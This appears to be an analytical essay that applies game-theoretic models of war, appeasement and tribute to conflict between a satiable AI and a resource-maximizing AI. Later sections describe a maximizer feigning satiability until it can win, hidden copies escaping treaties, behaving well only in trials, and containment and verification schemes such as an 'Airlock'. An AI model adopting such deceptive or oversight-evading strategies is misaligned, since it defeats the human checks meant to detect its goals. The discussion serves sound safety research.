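An agent's appetite for resources doesn't determine how patient it is. A maximizer could be willing to wait a million years for a larger total, or it could want as much as possible this year. A satiable agent could care only about the next decade, or it could want to be satisfied forever. There is no particular reason to expect M and S to discount the future equally.

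According to the publisher's announcement, conflict becomes hard to avoid when the likely winner is much more impatient than the likely loser. An impatient M wants its payments to rise quickly because distant gains are worth little to it, while a patient S cares about the long final period, when its utility in the table is only 0.20. When M's discount factor is 0.9 and war destroys 2%, S does better by fighting at the start if its own discount factor is above about 0.98. Peace is easy to keep when M is much more patient than S, because M accepts slow growth in its payments and S cares little about what it will lose later.

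But the difference in patience has to be large. At that threshold, M discounts the future more than five times as fast as S. If war destroys a fifth, no difference in patience gives S a reason to fight, because the payments never reach the 0.2 S needs.

Common knowledge could fail, for example, because M may not know how little S wants, or because the two may disagree about how much a transfer adds to M's strength. S can tolerate some of these errors because it can offer more than necessary without immediate loss. If war destroys at least a fifth, an offer of 0.8 is enough whatever M's chance of winning. If war destroys less, offering too much is riskier because it lets M demand part of what S needs sooner.

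### Small risks of war

So far, M can get no more from S's payments than it could get by fighting. Schwarz and Sonin's main result is that an aggressor can get far more through *brinkmanship*, by which they mean taking a visible action that may or may not lead to war. A gangster who fires a shot over somebody's head is making this kind of threat.

Suppose that M has 0.8, S has 0.2, and each has a fixed 50% chance of winning a war. M would get only 0.4 on average by fighting, so S can safely ignore a threat of all-out war. But M can send warships into S's waters and accept a small risk that the incident will escalate. If this persuades S to give up another 0.09, M gains that amount when war is avoided and loses 0.4 on average when war breaks out, so the risk is worth taking if it is below about 18%.

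Conceding would leave S with 0.11, a utility of 0.55. If S keeps refusing, M can keep creating incidents until a war is almost certain, and a war gives S a utility of only 0.5, so S does better to concede. Schwarz and Sonin prove that an aggressor can demand any concession smaller than what its victim would lose in a war, as long as each incident carries enough risk of war to matter but little enough to be worth repeating. This is true even if war would be bad for both sides.

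M carries out the threat because both sides expect S to stop paying for good if a refusal ever goes unpunished. Other expectations are equally consistent. If S believes that M will never risk war, and M knows that S will never pay, M gains nothing by trying and the payments stay at zero. In other outcomes, M has to create an incident every so often to remain credible. An incident every five years, each with a 2% risk of war, would mean about a one-in-three chance of war within a century.

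The party making the threat has to be able to carry it out a little at a time. Schwarz and Sonin suggest that a nuclear bomb may be less useful for extracting concessions than conventional weapons capable of the same total damage, because an air force can inflict that damage gradually. They also describe the French diplomat d'Eon, who had secret letters about Louis XV's plans to invade England. The king did not take d'Eon's demands seriously, because publishing all the letters would have ruined d'Eon. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with a few short extracts and hints of more. France let him stay in London and paid him an allowance.

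Schwarz and Sonin let only the aggressor threaten a risk of war, but S could do it too. S can't credibly threaten certain war over a tiny slice, but it might credibly threaten a 3% risk of war. If M took another 0.01, its expected loss from that risk would be 0.012, which is more than the slice is worth. S's expected loss would be 0.015 in utility, compared with 0.05 from losing the slice permanently. S would therefore have good reason to run the risk if it expected M to give the slice back.

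### A payer that may be unable to pay

A stream of payments also gives the payer repeated chances to fall short. Yared (2010), in *A dynamic theory of war and peace*, studies what happens when the receiver can't tell why the payer fell short. In each period, an aggressive country either goes to war or lets its rival make a concession. Sometimes the concession would be too difficult for the rival to make, perhaps because of opposition at home, but the aggressor sees only whether it was made.

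If it always forgave a missed payment, its rival would never pay. The rival will make a concession of size x only if

δ × (value of the future after paying − value of the future after not paying) ≥ x

The aggressor can create this difference by demanding more after a missed payment, which both sides prefer to fighting. But after a run of missed payments, the demands become so large that only the threat of war can make the rival meet them. If the rival then has another bad year, the aggressor goes to war, even though the rival may have been unable to pay. Yared concludes that war is necessary to sustain peace in this setting, since without it the rival would have no reason to pay.

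After a round of fighting, the aggressor may forgive its rival and try peace again. The two countries can keep alternating between war and peace indefinitely only if both are patient, war is very damaging, and concessions do little harm to the country making them. Otherwise they eventually end up in permanent war.

S seems able to meet these conditions while it is giving from its surplus. It also has little reason to lie, since it has no use for what it holds back, except perhaps to arm itself. But suppose S has promised M 0.8 of a normal harvest and the harvest falls by half. S then has only 0.5 to give, even if it keeps nothing. If M responds by asking for more next year, S would have to take it from the 0.2 it needs. From then on, S would have a motive to claim a bad harvest even when it hasn't had one. Letting M inspect the harvest would solve this problem, and so would a reserve that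 M couldn't seize.

### Tribute in practice

Beviá and Corchón's list of payers includes China's Song dynasty, which appeased the Liao empire on its northern border. Under a treaty of 1005, the Song sent the Liao silver and silk every year. The two sides raised the amount in 1042 and otherwise largely kept to the treaty for more than a century. The peace ended because the Jurchen, former subjects of the Liao, rebelled and founded the Jin state, and the Song, hoping to recover lost territory, agreed to join them in attacking the Liao. The Jin destroyed the Liao in 1125, then turned on the Song and captured their capital in 1127.

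The Song's payments lasted as long as neither side saw a better option, as Schwarz and Sonin's model would predict. But the Song, the side that was paying, broke the peace. A maximizer relying on S's payments might worry that S would do the same, although S would have less reason than the Song to want territory back.

Yared illustrates his model with the payments the United States made to the Barbary States of North Africa so that its merchant ships could pass safely through the Mediterranean. The United States missed several payments, partly because the federal budget was small and partly because Congress resisted. The ruler of Tripoli kept increasing his demands, and the dispute led to a war that lasted from 1801 to 1805. Peaceful relations then resumed for ten years, and the Americans were forgiven part of their debt. They missed more payments, and a second war followed in 1815. The United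 States won, and the tribute system ended.

English payments to the Vikings bought less time. King Ethelred paid a Danish army to leave in 1007, but another landed in 1009 under a different leader. Svein Forkbeard, whom Ethelred had also paid, conquered the country in 1013. A payment gives only its recipient a reason to hold back, and it may show other raiders that they could be paid too. Something similar may have happened earlier on the Continent. TheCollector's *The Vicious Viking Tax of Danegeld That Bankrupted Anglo-Saxon England* describes Vikings returning in 852 with more than 250 ships and receiving payment before they attacked anyone.

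These cases can't show how often tribute works. As Jackson and Morelli note, historians mostly study the wars that happened, so direct evidence of wars that a payment prevented is hard to find. In many cases the payers also wanted more than they had, and none was satiable in the way that S is. But the English and American cases do show two risks that S would face even with a limited appetite. It could run short in a bad year, and paying M would not protect it from anyone else.

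## The view that the satiable side must first learn what its rival wants

So far we have assumed that S knows it faces a maximizer. But a real rival might want a lot without wanting everything, in which case a large enough concession would end the dispute for good. Both kinds may open with the same demand, so S may have to respond before it knows which kind it faces.

### Conceding in order to find out

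Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, modeled this problem with Britain in the 1930s in mind. A declining state is unsure of a rising state's aims. If those aims are limited, the declining state does better to appease its rival with concessions. If they are unlimited, it does better to fight soon, because its chances are getting worse. Standing firm early would let it enter any war stronger, but would also make it more likely to fight a war that another concession would have prevented. Powell found that the declining state generally makes a series of concessions.

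In his later article on commitment problems, Powell describes how such a series of offers *screens* a rival. Each offer is better than the last, and a less dissatisfied rival settles sooner.

Suppose S and its rival each start with half of all resources. The rival may be content with a share of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, or it may be a maximizer, and S considers the four possibilities equally likely. S concedes a tenth of all resources at a time and waits to see whether the rival asks for more. S's chance of winning a war falls with each concession, following Fearon's curve with a = 0.5.

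| Rival's share | S's chance of winning a war | Chance that the rival is a maximizer if it still wants more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 45% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 100% |

All of these concessions leave S with the 0.2 it needs, so S gives up only strength to get the information. If S is patient, a single step is worth taking when it has at least about a 9% chance of satisfying the rival. If S is willing to go all the way to 0.8, its expected utility is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.33, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 from fighting at once. S should fight at once only if it is more than 75% sure that the rival is a maximizer.

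A maximizer (M) benefits when the satiable agent (S) is unsure what its rival wants. A patient S that knew it faced a maximizer would fight before giving up a tenth of everything in one step. Because S is unsure, M can take larger slices than Fearon's model allows. If the rival's economy were growing, S would also have less time to test what the rival wants, because S's odds of winning a fight would fall even while it waited.

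### Why a rival might want only a little

Schultz and Goemans compare standard bargaining models, in which every state wants more territory, with a model in which some states have limited aims. In the standard models, a challenger that demands little generally makes its threat to fight less credible. When a challenger has limited aims, a small demand can be credible and effective, and the resulting settlement can survive changes in relative power.

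The running example shows why. In this case, M starts with everything and a challenger threatens war. At even odds, M can expect 0.4 from fighting, so a maximizing challenger could demand 0.6. Any maximizer with some chance of winning could get more than 0.2. If a maximizer asked for exactly 0.2, M would conclude that the maximizer had no chance of winning and would refuse.

S would ask for 0.2 however strong it was. If M refused, S would have nothing, whereas a war would give it an even chance of being fully satisfied, so M has good reason to believe S would fight. If the challenger's chance of winning then rose to 0.9, a maximizer would raise its demand to 0.92, but S would still ask for 0.2.

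Schultz and Goemans tested these ideas with maps of the land that states claimed from each other between 1947 and 2000. The size of a claim was only weakly related to the two states' relative power, and even dramatic changes in power did not affect it. Challengers with smaller claims were more likely to receive some concession.

This is evidence that many states resemble S more than M, at least where land is concerned. But the link between small claims and concessions has other possible explanations. Holders may care less about small pieces of land. A state may also claim less than it wants, since it has a reason to start small if small claims tend to succeed. The pattern may not extend to AI systems, since an AI that wanted only matter and energy might not have to control any inhabitants.

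### What Britain learned about Germany

Before 1938, appeasement was a respectable word in British diplomacy. The National WWII Museum's *Appeasement and ‘Peace for Our Time’* quotes the foreign secretary Sir Austen Chamberlain using it in 1929 to describe his government's policy, alongside "reconciliation, and peace."

Germany annexed Austria in March 1938. Soon afterwards, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, wrote that taking Austria and the German-speaking parts of Czechoslovakia might be only the first step in an expansion to the east, but he warned against rushing to conclusions. At Munich that September, Britain and France let Germany take the German-speaking Sudetenland, and Germany agreed to respect the rest of Czechoslovakia.

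A leader who wanted only to unite German speakers could have made both demands. But in March 1939, Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, which such a leader would have had little reason to want. According to Powell, Britain then became increasingly confident that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that if Hitler really wanted land in the east, he saw no way of accommodating him. Britain got this information only after Germany had taken Czechoslovakia, which was itself a source of military strength.

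Powell thinks the usual theory, in which private information causes war, predicts the opposite of what happened here. If only a lack of information kept two sides from a deal, learning more should make war less likely. But Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler. Powell explains this by arguing that some rivals would fight even if each knew exactly what the other wanted. Uncertainty keeps such rivals at peace, so war becomes more likely as they learn about each other.

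Hitler was uncertain too, and he may have attacked only because he expected Britain to back down again. On August 25, 1939, he ordered an invasion of Poland for the next day. He canceled it less than four hours later, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. On August 31, according to the army's chief of staff, he still expected Britain and France to stay out.

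Powell concludes that Hitler probably would not have pressed Poland that spring if he had known that Britain would stand firm. But Powell thinks Hitler was willing to fight Britain eventually. In 1937, Hitler had told his commanders that Germany must gain its living space by 1943–45, when its relative strength would be greatest. In the summer of 1940, he attacked Britain because it had repeatedly refused to come to terms. On this reading, better information on the German side would have changed the date of the war but not prevented it. Powell acknowledges that this is a judgment about something that never happened.

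The British may also have conceded for reasons unrelated to testing Hitler. In *Rational Appeasement*, Treisman (2004) points out that Chamberlain took the Nazi threat seriously from the start. As chancellor of the exchequer in 1934, he proposed cutting imperial defense to pay for an air force that could deter Germany, and even suggested that Britain stop defending its naval base at Singapore. In December 1937, the chiefs of staff warned that they could not foresee a time when Britain could hold off Germany, Italy and Japan at once. Treisman adds that Chamberlain seems to have become more eager to appease as the evidence of Hitler's ambitions grew. If he had been conceding mainly to learn Hitler's aims, that evidence should have made him less eager.

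### What giving way reveals about the giver

The rival also learns something about the satiable side from a concession. Pericles warned the Athenians that if they accepted Sparta's ultimatum, a greater demand would follow immediately, because the Spartans would think Athens had given in out of fear.

Suppose that M doesn't know whether it faces S or another maximizer. At even odds, as before, S would concede up to 0.9 and another maximizer up to 0.6, while a war is worth 0.4 to M. If q is the chance that the other side is satiable, M compares two demands:

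- 0.6, which either opponent will accept
- 0.9, which is worth 0.9q + 0.4(1 − q) on average, because another maximizer would refuse it

The larger demand is better for M if q is above 0.4. S would therefore benefit if M thought S was probably another maximizer, because S would then keep 0.4, twice what it needs, instead of 0.1.

But Pericles's warning does not apply to this bargain. In *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013) studied a model of the same form and let the side making the demand withdraw it after its opponent had accepted. That side never gains by withdrawing. If M demands 0.9 and S accepts, M learns that S is satiable, but it has already demanded the most that S would give. If M demands 0.6, both kinds of opponent accept, so M learns nothing. Fey and colleagues found the same for a continuous range of opponent types. M weighs a larger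 gain against a greater risk of refusal when it makes its first demand, and an acceptance gives it no reason to weigh them differently.

This reassuring result depends on M knowing exactly how each kind of opponent will react. In *Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship*, Gieczewski (2023) lets the responder's willingness to accept vary a little from one period to the next, perhaps because the cost of fighting has changed. The proposer can't see these changes before making its demand.

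Suppose every opponent M might still be facing would accept M's current demand, even in its least tolerant mood. If M asks for slightly more, it will provoke a war only if its opponent is among the least tolerant of those possible and is also in one of its worst moods. If each has a 1% chance, the risk of war is one in 10,000, and M is almost sure to gain the extra amount. Halving the increase halves the gain but cuts the risk to about a quarter, so some small increase is always worth trying. When S accepts, M can all but rule out the least tolerant opponents, and the same reasoning supports another increase.

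Gieczewski proves that if the responding side cares only about the present, demands keep rising until that side is certain to break off the relationship at some point. The increases need not be steady. In the running example, M might begin near 0.6 because it thinks there is only a 30% chance that its opponent is satiable. It could then raise its demand little by little until it had seen enough tolerance to put the chance above 40%, and then jump to about 0.9.

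Unlike in Fearon's model, the satiable agent (S) may be as strong as ever. War starts because the unbounded agent (M) keeps testing S's limits and eventually makes a demand when S is in a bad mood.

Patience can protect S from this. If M could commit to its future demands and S were at least as patient as M, M would stop short of making war certain, because S might otherwise fight much earlier over demands it expected years later. Even if M couldn't commit, S could deter a small increase by treating it as a sign that far worse demands would follow. But Gieczewski finds that this deterrent may fail if S can't tell a slightly larger demand from bad luck. A clear, visible boundary might therefore protect S better than a share it has to estimate, because M couldn't disguise a violation as an accident.

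### Concessions that do not look weak

Other rivals may be watching how S deals with M. In an influential group of economic models, a defender that fights the first challenger can deter later ones, even if it would privately prefer to give way. If it concedes, the others learn that it is weak and have reason to challenge it too.

Treisman argues that this reasoning leaves out what a defender loses in the first fight. In his model, the defender faces two challengers in turn. It may be strong, meaning it can win what is at stake by fighting, or weak, and the challengers don't know which. Fighting the first challenger leaves even a strong defender with less strength for the second.

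For example, suppose winning a dispute adds 1.5 to the defender's payoff, fighting subtracts 1, and one fight halves what a strong defender can win in the next dispute. If the defender fights the first challenger, fighting the second would win it only 0.75, less than the 1 it would lose by fighting. The second challenger knows the defender won't fight again, so it attacks, and the defender ends up with 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 in all. If the defender gives way to the first challenger, a strong defender could still win 1.5 from the second, which is more than it would lose by fighting. The second challenger therefore backs off if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the defender is strong, and the defender gets 1.5 without fighting. A weak defender can also give way to the first challenger, so the concession doesn't reveal which kind it is.

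Treisman finds this pattern in the British Empire. In 1895–96, Britain gave way to the United States in a dispute over Venezuela's border. France did not conclude that Britain would give way everywhere. When British and French expeditions met at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, Britain mobilized its navy and France backed down.

Spain under Philip IV did the opposite and fought for its reputation on several fronts. Its campaigns in Italy reduced funding for its forces in the Netherlands from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch responded with more attacks and captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628. Treisman offers these cases as illustrations, not as a test of his model, and two empires are too few to show how often conceding works better than fighting.

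S could use the same strategy if M were only one of several threats, giving M part of its surplus and saving its weapons for the others. But the strategy makes sense only if conceding weakens S less than fighting would. In Treisman's model, a defender that concedes loses only the disputed stake, whereas S might have to give M much of what S needs to deter anyone.

Levine and Ohanian ask what a concession reveals when the same challenger may return. In their model, a small attack may come before a larger one. Some challengers make the first attack whatever the consequences. The "sincere" ones among them then stop, while the "hard" ones attack again. An ordinary challenger attacks only if it expects to gain. The defender announces in advance how it will punish each attack, and it can later abandon this commitment by accepting a loss.

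By waiting for a second attack, the defender avoids punishing sincere challengers who would have stopped anyway. If a fifth of challengers will attack regardless of the threat, half of those will attack again, and each punishment reduces the defender's payoff by 2, then threatening to punish the first attack gives the defender an expected loss of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Threatening to punish only the second gives an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.2. With suitable penalties, either threat would deter an ordinary challenger, so the defender does better to punish only the second attack.

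If defenders would lose enough by abandoning the commitment, both strong and weak ones let the first attack pass, and ordinary challengers still stay away because they expect punishment for the second. Levine and Ohanian therefore describe appeasement as a sign of strength in this case. If weak defenders would lose little by abandoning their commitments, a strong defender may have to punish the first attack to show that it is strong. A defender that doesn't punish is then plainly weak, and the larger attack follows.

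Levine and Ohanian put Chamberlain in the first group. He let Hitler have the Sudetenland but was committed to punishing a larger attack, and he declared war over Poland. In their terms, he was unlucky to face a hard challenger. They also call Turkey a sincere challenger because it invaded Cyprus in 1974 and attempted nothing larger in the next 49 years. But nobody could have been sure of that in 1974, and a label that depends on what the challenger does later can't help a defender decide what to do.

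The larger disagreement with Powell is over whether waiting weakens the defender. Levine and Ohanian's defender is as able to punish the second attack as the first, while Powell's declining state gets weaker as it learns. Waiting is therefore safer for S if its surplus has little military value. S would also need something that penalized it for backing down over the 0.2 it needs. Without that, M would expect S to accept one more small loss to avoid a war, as in Fearon's model.

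### How a satiable AI could prove that it is satiable

If humans believed that an AI would never want more than 0.2, they would have much less reason to fear its growth. A satiable AI would gladly tell them so, but a maximizer would make the same claim for as long as it was too weak to take more. Humans therefore couldn't tell from the claim alone which kind of AI they faced.

Years of good behavior are better evidence, but a patient maximizer could behave well for years too. Suppose a maximizer could get 0.4 of everything from now on by openly threatening war. If it pretended to be satiable, it would get 0.2 each year while it grew. Once it had a 90% chance of winning, it could expect 0.72 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, pretending is better if the wait is no more than nine years. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would wait up to 95 years. A maximizer can be exposed by a trial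 period only if the trial lasts longer than it is willing to wait, and Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient.

Imitation would also defeat the series of concessions described earlier. A maximizer that recognized the concessions as a test could stop asking at 0.8, let S believe it was satisfied, and return when it was stronger. So S could rely on its rival's stopping only if the rival could not gain much strength in the meantime.

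A more convincing proof would be an action by which a maximizer would lose far more than a satiable agent would. Refusing resources above 0.2 is one candidate, but the calculation above shows that a patient maximizer would also refuse them for a while in the hope of taking everything later. The AI would therefore also have to give up the means of taking more. If it permanently limited itself to a 25% chance of winning a war, a maximizer could expect only 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 from fighting, no more than it already had. It would gain nothing by waiting and would have no reason to imitate a satiable AI on these terms.

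A satiable AI could accept this limit if the other side wanted only to be safe. But a maximizer could exploit the AI's weakness and cut its share to 0.05, which the AI would accept because war would be no better. Unless someone could inspect its goals directly, the AI would have to learn what its rival wanted before it could safely prove its own goals.

A satiable AI might not want to prove that it is satiable. A maximizer that can set the terms demands more from an agent it knows to be satiable, so a satiable AI facing one has a reason to seem greedier than it is. An observer could also mistake a satiable AI that is arming to defend its share for a maximizer preparing to attack, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone.

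## The view that AI systems could bind themselves

States have no reliable way to bind themselves to an agreement, and most of the theory of war assumes this. An AI, however, might be able to show a rival the code that governs its behavior, or rewrite its own goals so that it no longer wants to break a deal. S could then rely on a promise from M even if M would otherwise have gained by breaking it.

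### What M would gain by binding itself

M gains the most from being able to bind itself when S would otherwise fight. In the earlier example, S attacked because M's odds were about to improve, and M could expect 0.4 of every harvest. If M had been able to bind itself, it could have expected 0.9. Of this 0.5 gain, 0.2 is what the war would have destroyed, and 0.3 comes out of what S would have held on average after the war.

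M can gain by binding itself even when S would never fight. Suppose they start with equal shares, each side's chance of winning equals its share, and δ is 0.9. If M takes S's resources gradually, as in Fearon's model, its own share will average about 0.847, with later years counted for less. But for the first few years, S still holds resources it has no use for. If M instead took 0.86 at once and bound itself never to take more, it would do slightly better, and S's average utility would rise from 0.5 to 0.7.

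S would have to get this guarantee before handing anything over. Once M holds 0.8, it can expect an average of 0.96 from further slicing, so it has no reason to guarantee S more than 0.04.

### Programs that read each other's code

One possible device is a program that reads its opponent's program before deciding what to do. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how this could solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. In the version in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both betray. A player who betrays a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator loses 1.

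Suppose one player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and betrays otherwise. The other player cannot do better than to submit the same program, since any other program would get at most 0.

Requiring an exact match is fragile, because two programs can behave identically but be written differently. A more flexible program searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two such programs might seem to be stuck waiting for each other, but they cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs:

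1. If there were a short enough proof that both programs cooperate, both would find it and cooperate.
2. The proof system can itself prove step 1.
3. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement.
4. The proof therefore exists, and both programs find it.

In a deal with M, S's program would hand over its surplus only if it could prove that M's program would never take more than 0.8. M's program would stop at 0.8 only if it could prove that S would hand over the surplus and not attack. This would help Fearon's gunslingers because a program that can read its opponent's plans can respond to a betrayal before it happens.

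According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure for itself, even if the players meet only once. This allows many deals, including ones that leave S with very little.

### Joint successors and rewritten goals

M and S could also build a new AI together and give it control of all their resources. Each could watch the other's contribution during construction, which may be easier than checking a finished AI that a rival built alone. The successor would pursue a weighted mix of both goals:

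w × x + (1 − w) × min(y/0.2, 1)

Here w is the weight on M's goal. After the merger, there would be no separate M to demand another slice.

But S's share would change abruptly with the weight. Until S has 0.2, each unit of resources adds 5(1 − w) to the total if it goes to S and w if it goes to M. The successor therefore gives S its full 0.2 if w is below 5/6 and nothing if w is above that. The table compares S with an agent whose utility levels off gradually, as in Forethought's proposal. That agent's utility from a share y is 1 − e^(−20y), which is 0.98 at a share of 0.2.

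| Weight on M's goal | S's share | Share of an agent whose appetite fades gradually | That agent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.05 |

M and S would have to bargain over the weights, and a side with a weak bargaining position would have less influence on the merged goal. The *Nash bargaining solution*, a well-known rule for fair division, picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains compared with war. In the running example, it gives S its full 0.2 as long as M's chance of winning is no more than 0.8. If M's chance is 0.9, S gets 0.15. If M can dictate terms at those odds, S gets only 0.02. A weighted sum can't reliably produce such intermediate shares for S, so the two would have to write S's share into the successor's goal directly.

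A merger does let S bargain only once, at today's odds. If those odds are even and M's are rising, S does much better by merging now than by waiting.

Third, M could rewrite its own goal to include the treaty. For example, its new utility could be x minus a penalty in any year when S has less than 0.2. A penalty larger than 0.2 would be enough, since M could gain at most 0.2 a year by taking everything S has. M would then dislike breaking the treaty even if S could never detect the breach. It would also want its successors to keep the treaty, for the same reason that it now wants them to gather resources.

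M's present goal gives it a reason to accept this change if the alternative is war. But the clause would need careful wording, because M might satisfy it by altering S so that S no longer objected to losing its resources, or the clause might lapse if S ceased to exist. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the everyday example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates to match, so an agent could obey every clause and still arrange a useless trip.

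### Revealing a secret only to a rival that won't exploit it

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs, has done much of the work on such devices. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, its researchers Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) call a conflict costly if everyone involved would have preferred some other outcome. They consider two reasons why AIs with very general abilities might still fight: great capability may not be enough to avoid a costly conflict, and a war that humans would consider costly might not be costly to the AIs, for instance if it destroyed only things they did not value.

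Private information is one cause of the first kind of conflict. Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, imagine two countries on the verge of war over a territory. The second country's army may be strong or weak, and the country has a vulnerable point in one of two places. If it lets inspectors in to prove that its army is strong, they will also discover the vulnerable point, and the first country can launch a surprise attack there. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection and end up in a war that inspection would have prevented.

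To solve this, Di Giovanni and Clifton give each player a device that can read the other players' devices before it chooses an action and decides whether to reveal its owner's private information. Whatever it reveals is verifiably true. They prove that the payoffs players can get in equilibrium, where nobody gains on average by switching devices alone, are exactly those that meet two conditions:

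- The payoffs are *feasible*, which means that some joint plan produces them. The plan may depend on everyone's private information and on a shared random signal.
- They are *interim individually rational*. For each player, the others must have a way to punish it that would leave it no better off than these payoffs do, whatever its private information is. The others may share their secrets with each other when they do this, but not with the player they are punishing.

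In the proposed equilibrium, every player submits a device that, if all the other devices match, reveals its owner's secrets and carries out the joint plan. If one player submits anything else, the other devices reveal nothing to it and punish that player. In the war example, the second country could reveal its strength to a device that would accept a fair split and not exploit the weak point.

This shows that peace is possible in such cases but doesn't determine the terms. If M and S have no secrets and war is the worst that each can do to the other, the result allows every division in the original bargaining range, with M's share anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9.

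S could use such a device to avoid being penalized for being satiable. Suppose again that M doesn't know whether it faces S or another maximizer, and would demand 0.9 if q, the chance that it faces S, were above 0.4. S could prove that it is satiable, but only to a program that will take no more than 0.8 from a satiable opponent. A maximizer couldn't produce this proof, so M would demand 0.6 from it. M would average 0.8q + 0.6(1 − q), which is more than it could get without the proof if q is below two-thirds. Above that, M would do better to demand 0.9 and risk a war.

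Showing a rival the whole program could reveal the secret before the device could protect it. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code that makes decisions separate from the code that holds private information. They also suggest putting copies of both AIs in a sealed environment where they can inspect each other fully but send out only what their devices allow. If a copy tried to leak anything else, the environment would delete its contents.

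Some disclosure may require much less than this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes ways for an agent to prove that it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its balance. S might similarly prove that it could inflict serious losses without revealing where its weapons are.

### Proving which program is in charge

M could show S a peaceful program and run a different one. A player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always swap its program for one that takes any action the player chooses in the actual encounter, without changing anything its opponent sees. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can do this and neither picks its program at random, the game has the same outcomes as it would without readable programs, so both players betray in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

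Tests of behavior can miss such deviations. If S can observe only how M's program behaves in a set of trials, M can keep the treaty in every trial and break it in any situation it can distinguish from a trial. A large enough drop in S's chance of winning a war might be one such situation.

Better verification doesn't necessarily benefit S. When M sets the terms and S is only 51% sure that M will keep its promise, M has to offer S a share of about 0.196. If inspection raised S's confidence to 90%, M would need to offer only 0.111. S would be just as willing to sign, but most of the gain would go to M.

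Ciliberto and colleagues propose a way to bind an AI without understanding its mind. The AI runs inside an *Airlock*, a sealed system that controls all the AI's access to the outside world. Before each action, the AI must supply a machine-checkable proof that the action will not break the contract in any outcome allowed by a model of its effects. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. In their example, a travel agency's AI must keep a family's spending below €2,000 and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The AI tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the booking fails because the hotel does not have the required rating.

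They prove that the contract's terms hold at every moment, even if the AI is malicious. This still requires the parties to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each action does in the world. The method therefore seems better suited to hotel bookings than to a treaty between M and S:

- Before every significant action, M would have to prove that the action left S with its 0.2. It could do nothing whose effects on S it couldn't model, which might make the treaty very expensive for M.
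- M would own most of the world, and might be able to seize the machines that ran the Airlock. No proof about software can prevent that if the treaty leaves M with enough physical power.
- M might have a copy outside the Airlock. The contract binds only the copy inside.

Hidden copies threaten the other devices too. M could rewrite its goals but leave an unaltered copy somewhere, or hold back some of its resources when it merged with S. A hidden copy with 1% of all resources would have a 9% chance of defeating everyone else on the curve used earlier for defense dominance, which has an exponent of 0.5. Its chance would be about 0.01% with an exponent of 2, where offense is dominant. Defense dominance best protects S from gradual concession, but it also makes a small hidden reserve more dangerous.

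Even without cheating, S might not be able to tell what M's program would do. Di Giovanni and Clifton note that an AI's commitments may be implicit in the many numerical settings of a neural network. They doubt that separately trained AIs could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had deliberately coordinated. They wrote in 2023 that no existing AI system or human institution was as transparent as their result requires.

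### The race to make demands first

An AI that can bind itself to keep a promise may also be able to bind itself to carry out a threat. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers race toward each other, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. *The Commitment Races problem* argues that agents who care only about consequences have a similar reason to commit to demands as early as possible. If two such agents commit before learning of each other's commitments, they may lock themselves into a disaster.

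DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before finding out that the demands are incompatible.

Such a clash is less likely with S because S has no reason to demand more than 0.2. The two can clash only if M insists on more than 0.8. Suppose M could safely have 0.8 but considers committing to 0.9. M would gain 0.1 if S gave way, but lose 0.4 if S had already committed to fight for 0.2. M should take the risk only if it thinks the chance that S has already committed is below 20%. A maximizer that could safely have half, and considered demanding 0.6 from another maximizer, would take the risk if it thought the chance of a clash was below 50%.

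M and S can still clash if they disagree about what is fair. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies, but define bullying by different bargaining rules. One uses the Nash solution and the other the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. At even odds, the Nash solution gives S 0.2 of all resources, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it about 0.183. If S binds itself to the first rule and M to the second, they will fight over a difference of less than 2% of all resources.

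DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, explains why AIs may not be able to avoid this just by making their demands conditional on each other's. In his model, two AIs called Alice and Bob first choose which commitments to make and how much to learn about each other's. Once each knows the other's final program, the programs exchange demands. If the demands are compatible, Alice and Bob divide the resource. If not, each does whatever its program prescribes for a failed negotiation, which may mean war.

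Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. Similarly, if S's code shows that it would accept 0.1 to avoid a war, M's program could read this and demand 0.9.

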